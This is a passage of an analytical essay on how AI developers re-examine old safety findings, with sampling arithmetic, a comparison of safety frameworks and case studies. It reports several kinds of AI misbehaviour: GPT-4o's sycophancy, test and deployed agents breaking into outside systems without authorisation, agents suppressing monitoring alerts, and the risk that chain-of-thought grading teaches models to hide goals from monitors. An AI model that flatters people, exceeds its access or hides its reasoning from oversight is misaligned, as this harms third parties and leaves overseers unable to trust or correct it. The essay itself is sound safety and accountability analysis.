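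The runs also have to be independent. Anthropic points out that repeated samples from the same moment in a record are highly correlated, so taking more of them adds little precision. Suppose the 300 runs are ten continuations from each of 30 starting points, and continuations from the same point always give the same result. The developer then has only 30 independent results, and the true failure rate could be as high as about 9.5 percent.

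### Searching old records

A random check of old records works well for common faults. If 1 percent of runs contain a problem, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include one. Serious incidents may be much rarer. If *k* of *N* records contain an incident, a random sample of *n* finds at least one with a probability of about

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵏ

In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in its 141,006 runs. One incident involved four runs and the other two involved one each, so six runs were affected. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding at least one of the six, and a 95 percent chance would have required checking about 55,400.

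Finding one affected run is much easier than finding every incident. A sample of 55,400 runs would have had only a 39 percent chance of including the single Mythos 5 run, which Anthropic later considered the most worrying. To have a 95 percent chance of finding all three incidents, reviewers would have had to read about 137,400 runs, nearly the whole collection, and recognise every incident they saw.

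A targeted search is therefore better for rare incidents, but it can only find those in the runs it covers. Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because it believed Claude could have reached the internet in them, but it had missed another set of runs with internet access. In August it found a fourth incident in that set, bringing the number of affected runs to seven. Reviewers would not have found this incident by reading more of the original runs.

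### What the developers' own rules require

The largest developers have written rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protections, but the rules are less clear about when to reconsider a model already released. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on regular reports, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* relies mainly on changes to a model or its use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a decision every six months to meet the company's commitments under the EU Code.

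| Company and rules | Trigger | Interval | Who decides | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | The next Risk Report, which covers every publicly deployed model | 3 to 6 months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The report, noting each redaction |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | A significant change in use, an unexpectedly large gain in ability, or evidence that protections are failing | None fixed | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Results for major deployments, redacted where necessary |
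| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Reasonable grounds to think the basis for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined | Every 6 months for the most capable models | OpenAI, with EU oversight by the board of its Irish company | Details in system cards or other reports at launch |

Anthropic's fixed interval is valuable because the company looks at a model again even if nobody suspects an error. But a Risk Report does not have to include new tests of every model, and Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together. Its two grounds for publishing an extra analysis between reports both concern models with greater abilities or risks than earlier ones. If an engineer finds a fault in an old test, the policy lets Anthropic wait until the next report to publish the correction, although it can publish sooner. The reports also do not have to cover retired models, even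 if a newer model's safety finding depends on an older model's, as Opus 5's did on Fable 5's.

Anthropic's own experts draft the Risk Reports. Outside review is required in only two cases. The first is when a report covers models able to automate AI research and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The second is when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, asks for a review. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still largely rely on self-reporting.

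Under its six-monthly check, OpenAI need not update a model's report if the model's abilities have not materially changed since the last update, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the EU Code. The first exception is a weakness because better elicitation reveals abilities without changing them. OpenAI could therefore read it as covering the kind of discovery that most often makes an old finding wrong. The duty to respond when a finding's basis has been undermined might still apply, but someone would have to notice the problem first, and the duty covers only models under the EU's AI Act.

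Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies critical levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risks without further protections. According to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version also introduced lower "tracked" levels, which prompt a proportionate assessment before a model becomes that dangerous. In its summary of the framework, the company promises to detect when models reach the critical levels "throughout the model lifecycle". That should include released models, but it is a much looser commitment than a report every six months. ConductAtlas explains that an internal governance body must approve the safety case before a broad release. New evidence about the model can still arrive at any time after that approval.

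OpenAI is also rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, a change it announced in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It continued to use the existing version for its Astra model, which it had thought might have reached the framework's critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, after more tests, the company concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI revised its assessment before releasing the model, when it could still strengthen the protections without recalling anything.

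It is less certain who at OpenAI would re-test an older model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. Breaking up such a team could bring new reviewers to its old findings, but it would scatter the people who know how the original tests worked.

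## How AI developers have re-examined their past findings

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its chatbot days after releasing it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old training and testing records, found mistakes, and had to decide whether earlier conclusions still held.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

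OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company had thought the update was good enough to release. The model did well on standard sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the test results and released the update. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

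OpenAI's A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked. One change in the update rewarded the model during training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up, and the A/B tests also count thumbs-up ratings. If people like being flattered, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and a test based on their ratings then counts the flattery as an improvement.

Suppose that 10 percent of updates have a serious flaw in their behaviour, and that testers feel uneasy about half of the flawed updates and a tenth of the sound ones. An update that makes testers uneasy then has about a 36 percent chance of being flawed (0.05/(0.05 + 0.09)). If flawed and sound updates are equally likely to do well in the A/B test, a good result leaves that chance at 36 percent. A good result would bring it back down to 10 percent only if it were five times as likely for a sound update as for a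 flawed one.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night, and on Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation that week and a much fuller one on May 2. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who had called the first explanation "relatively thin", was delighted with the second.

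OpenAI admitted in the fuller account that releasing the update had been "the wrong call". It changed its release rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a release even if the metrics were good, and said it would add tests for sycophancy. It also promised to announce small updates as well as large ones. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

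OpenAI did reverse its decision, but doing so was unusually easy. Millions of people had already seen the problem, so the company couldn't have hidden it. The decision was only a few days old, and OpenAI could still switch back to the previous version. By contrast, a drug regulator that withdraws an approval often has no older drug that works as well.

OpenAI's written admission that it was wrong to release a sycophantic model could still prove expensive, because an opponent can often use such a statement in court. At least eight states were suing OpenAI by November 2026 over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). They accuse the chatbot of pretending to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children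 and will keep improving the model.

### Training that graded the chain of thought

Developers check a model's chain of thought for signs that it is planning something harmful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) called this an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. OpenAI had earlier found that its models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor, but warned that this might not last.

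Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if it includes the reasoning that drives the model's actions. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave out anything that looks bad and still act on it.

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally created this risk in several models it had already released. The models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 Instant, and GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4 mini, according to the post *AI News*. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI uses other AI models as graders to score a record of what the model did, and the score helps determine the reward. Some graders had been able to see the chain of thought as well as the answer.

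OpenAI discovered the mistake itself. It had built a system to detect this kind of training automatically, and ran it on past training runs. It then investigated whether the models had become harder to monitor, and concluded that the training was unlikely to have had a substantial effect.

Before publishing its findings, OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (CoT is chain of thought and RL is reinforcement learning) mostly agrees with OpenAI but explains what OpenAI's evidence could have missed.

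OpenAI made two main arguments. First, letting the graders see the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the scores they gave. Second, a measure of how easy the models were to monitor stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that Instant's score on this measure was unaffected.

This rules out a large effect on the graders, but a small one might still do damage. Graders can disagree simply because OpenAI words their instructions differently. If that happens 3 percent of the time, as Redwood thinks plausible, OpenAI could not detect whether the chain of thought caused disagreements in a further 1 percent of cases.

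Redwood Research gives an example of how this could matter. The affected grader scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. Suppose the model mentioned wanting power for itself in 0.1 percent of those, and the grader marked it down. This would affect only about 15 in every million attempts. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) But the model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals. The rest of its reasoning would look the same, so the measure of how easy it was to monitor would not change.

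Whether so few examples could teach a model anything depends on how much training it had. OpenAI knows the amount but treats it as commercially sensitive. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. If the chain of thought changed 1 percent of the affected grader's scores, the model would have learned the wrong lesson from up to 1.5 billion tokens.

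OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the chain of thought. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model had, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounded. But a model might learn to hide rare remarks about its goals much faster than it learns to sound confident, and Redwood wants OpenAI to test this.

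Redwood thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the mistake had caused. For example, if the news had raised someone's estimate of the risk from 1 percent to 6 percent, the evidence should bring it back down to about 2 percent. Redwood estimated a chance of perhaps 3 percent that the models had learned to hide something like a desire for power. Even if they had, the chain of thought would probably reveal a harmful action the model was about to take. The bigger problem would be that researchers missed evidence of bad goals, and that later models trained on these models' writing might pick up the same goals.

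Redwood considered OpenAI's case very reasonable for readers who give the company the benefit of the doubt, but "absolutely not convincing" for those who suspect it of reporting only favourable evidence. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, but on some points its staff said a problem was unlikely and could not share their reasons.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward system while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller number during the training of Opus 4.6. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after noticing the smaller error. OpenAI's automatic scan is the kind of change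 Redwood had in mind, because it can also catch future errors.

OpenAI kept its conclusion that people can monitor these models, but changed how it checks their training. It had far less reason to disclose this mistake than it had with GPT-4o, because outsiders cannot see how it trains its models and would have struggled to find the mistake themselves. But Anthropic had already admitted to the same error, which made disclosure less embarrassing, and OpenAI could also present evidence that the mistake had done little harm. The case therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if its investigation had found serious harm.

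### Anthropic's search of its old tests

Anthropic reviewed its hacking tests after OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had assumed that its own tests were sealed off from the internet, and had told its models so. It started checking on July 23 and halted all its hacking tests the same day. By July 24, it had gone through 141,006 evaluation runs and found the three break-ins described in earlier sections.

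The earliest break-ins happened in April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months. Anthropic and Irregular had not noticed the break-ins, and neither had the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach. Anthropic conceded that it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections beforehand, monitored the tests as they ran, or read the records more thoroughly.

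The search took only two days, so the effort involved probably wasn't why Anthropic hadn't done it before. In the public-interest test, *C* had been low all along. OpenAI's disclosure raised *p*, because if one leading developer's tests had leaked, another's might have too. It also raised the exposure probability, since reporters were now likely to ask every developer the same question. A company would therefore have started looking that week whether it cared only about safety or only about its reputation.

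Anthropic did the review with Irregular, so the two organisations whose mistake caused the problem also investigated it. The later discovery of a fourth break-in, in runs the first search had left out, shows why an outside check would be useful. When Anthropic published the results on July 30, it said it was discussing an independent review with METR, which would be able to read all the records and run some tests on the models.

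Anthropic promised to monitor test records continuously, build better tools for investigating them, and check its suppliers more carefully. It did not announce a change to its safety findings about the models. Six runs would hardly affect the average score of a large test. But Anthropic did not say how many of the other runs had a live internet connection, or whether the connection had made their tasks easier or harder. A reviewer would need both answers to judge whether the old scores were still valid.

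Anthropic also suggested that more advanced models might behave better, since the newest of the three had stopped after identifying its target as real. But it warned against relying on this interpretation because the three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

### OpenAI's search of its agents' past activity

OpenAI had seen its models misbehave before they attacked Hugging Face, but it hadn't usually treated this as something to report to the people affected. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," the company wrote in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE. It described such behaviour in system cards and other research publications. If an agent left messages on a stranger's website, OpenAI might learn from the incident without the owner ever hearing about it.

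The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own tests until the weekend of July 18, and told Hugging Face on July 20. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI. OpenAI later acknowledged that one of its teams had seen agents using the internet without permission as early as late May.

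OpenAI learned the extent of the problem in stages. By July 30 it had disclosed that the agents had also got into accounts on four other services during the same incident (eSecurity Planet, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026). In August it published a full technical report on the attack. OpenAI said outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had helped it check its understanding of what happened.

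Independent researchers then found activity beyond the original attack. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had made almost 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry website run by a high school teacher. The agents had also exchanged more than 100 messages on public text-sharing sites, and researchers linked them to tens of thousands of requests for one page on a university's website. The researchers didn't need OpenAI's permission because the agents had left public traces, which outsiders seldom have when the mistake is inside a training run.

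By the autumn OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of old records, working backwards one month at a time. In *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, Zahn cites OpenAI's estimate that a person would need about 66 million years to read that much plain text. The company used about 7,000 of Nvidia's advanced AI chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. After a first broad search, AI systems narrowed down the possible cases in three rounds, and human investigators examined those that remained.

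This is the most expensive of the four reviews. OpenAI expected it to take months, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*. At $500,000 a day, six months would cost about $90 million. The filtering is also bound to lose some real cases. If each of the three rounds kept 90 percent of the real cases, the investigators would see only 73 percent of them (0.9³).

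By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It sends a notice if a model bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services. It also sends one when it is unsure whether information was meant to be public. The total therefore covers more than break-ins, and a developer with a stricter rule for sending notices could have had the same incidents and sent far fewer.

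In the best-documented case, OpenAI's models used four Australian government bodies' websites in June in ways that OpenAI said were unauthorised. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the confirmed unauthorised access was limited to a Medicare statistics portal, and that the activity on the other sites involved public information. OpenAI says the models did not access any individual's medical or criminal records. It found the activity in mid-August but notified the agencies only between September 10 and September 24, and published its account on September 28.

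After a month of searching, OpenAI had not found another incident as serious as the Hugging Face attack, but it expected to send more notices. It had also tightened its agents' internet access, separated its research environments from one another and expanded its monitoring. These changes are important, as is the decision to tell people when a model has interfered with their systems. But OpenAI describes the search as a way to find incidents and the organisations affected. A separate review would have to determine whether the safety conclusions in OpenAI's old system cards are still sound, given what it now knows about its models' behaviour.

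### California's complaint

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. No court has tested any of his allegations (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that the company assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents were already outside their test environment.

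According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. The number is hard to judge without knowing what OpenAI counted as losing control. It also isn't directly comparable with the 100 organisations OpenAI notified, because a single loss of control might affect many organisations or none.

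The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Bonta opened it in September and sent a subpoena later that month. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI refused to detail all the incidents it knew about, and that it had so far supplied a small amount of public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

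OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. He also pointed to its work since July, including publishing its technical report and an independent one, notifying affected organisations and strengthening its safeguards.

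Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI has published more about its agents' misbehaviour than the law clearly required, but it may also have given the state less than the subpoena demanded. A company can be open about the incidents it chooses to describe and still be reluctant to hand over a complete list.

The allegation that OpenAI misled the public matters most for old safety findings. If a court agrees that OpenAI's assurances were deceptive, developers will have a stronger reason to check whether what they said about a model last year is still true. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta is relying on a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. That law is not specific to AI, so other developers could face the same kind of claim in California.

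But the lawsuit could also make developers less willing to admit mistakes, because the state has drawn on OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta cites, for example, the company's report in October that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

In the first section's example, admitting an error cost $60 million and being exposed cost $300 million, so admission was cheaper if the chance of exposure was above 20 percent. If the organisation also expected a $60 million lawsuit in either case, admission would cost $120 million and exposure $360 million, raising the threshold to 33 percent. The threshold would return to 20 percent only if a lawsuit after exposure cost $300 million, five times as much as one after an admission. Courts and regulators that want developers to admit errors therefore have to penalise them much less when they do.

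### Comparing the reviews

| Review | What prompted it | Who did it | What changed | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Users' reactions | OpenAI | OpenAI withdrew the update and changed its release rules | Within about a week of the release |
| Chain-of-thought grading | A new scan of old training runs | OpenAI, with comments from Redwood Research | OpenAI kept its conclusion and began checking for the error automatically | May 7, 2026 |
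| Anthropic's hacking tests | OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face | Anthropic and Irregular | Anthropic changed how it runs and monitors tests | July 30, 2026 |
| OpenAI's past agent activity | The Hugging Face attack, then outside discoveries | OpenAI, with outside advisers on the attack | OpenAI tightened its controls and began notifying more organisations | In stages from July 2026 |

Only the GPT-4o review reversed a decision to release a model. In the other three, the developers changed how they train, test or monitor models. Those changes may well have been the right response, since nobody has shown that grading the chain of thought made OpenAI's models dangerous, and the break-ins happened during testing, without the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI put on their public products. But the changes also fit the pattern from the first section, in which organisations find it easier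 to change their practices than their findings.

None of the four reviews began with a formal request. The NTSB and the NRC have rules for receiving petitions, but AI developers have no comparable procedure for someone who doubts a safety finding. OpenAI's testers did express unease about GPT-4o before its release, and two employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI went ahead in both cases and looked again only after something had gone wrong in public.

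Exposure, or the risk of it, explains most of this behaviour fairly well, because in three of the cases the error was already public or likely to come out. It explains the chain-of-thought disclosure least well, because OpenAI went looking for an error that outsiders were unlikely to discover. Some of its staff evidently wanted to know whether something had gone wrong in training their models, which is a separate motive from protecting the company's reputation.

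The cases provide much less evidence about escalation of commitment. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, before it had spent long defending it. The other reviews mostly concerned mistakes the companies hadn't known they were making, such as a grader with access to too much information or a test environment with an open connection. People don't have the same reason to justify an accident as they do a choice. A better test would be a developer's decision on whether to withdraw a profitable model after publicly calling it safe for a year.

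In all four cases, the company that made the mistake also led the investigation into how serious it was. Outsiders helped most when they could work from their own evidence, as the researchers who traced OpenAI's agents did. Redwood could improve OpenAI's argument about the chain of thought but had to take several of the underlying facts on trust. The four assessors that OpenAI invited later in 2026 face a similar difficulty, because OpenAI limits what they can see.

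### Reviews that never happened

These cases are public because the developers published them, or because outsiders found part of the evidence first. If a developer receives a warning about an old test and decides not to investigate, it has no reason to announce that. A developer that reopened four of five questioned findings would therefore look the same from outside as one that reopened four of fifty.

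Developers may also be more willing to publish a review that finds no serious damage. Suppose a developer investigates 20 mistakes and finds that 15 were harmless and five did serious damage. It then publishes its reviews of all the harmless mistakes but only two of the others. Even if every published review is accurate, readers will see 17 reviews and conclude that 88 percent of mistakes are harmless, when the true figure is 75 percent.

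A developer could correct this by keeping a list of every serious request to re-examine a finding, with the decision and the reasons, and letting an outsider count the requests. California's lawsuit may reveal some of this information anyway. During discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other, the state could ask for internal warnings that OpenAI received and chose not to pursue. If the two sides settle before then, those warnings may stay private.
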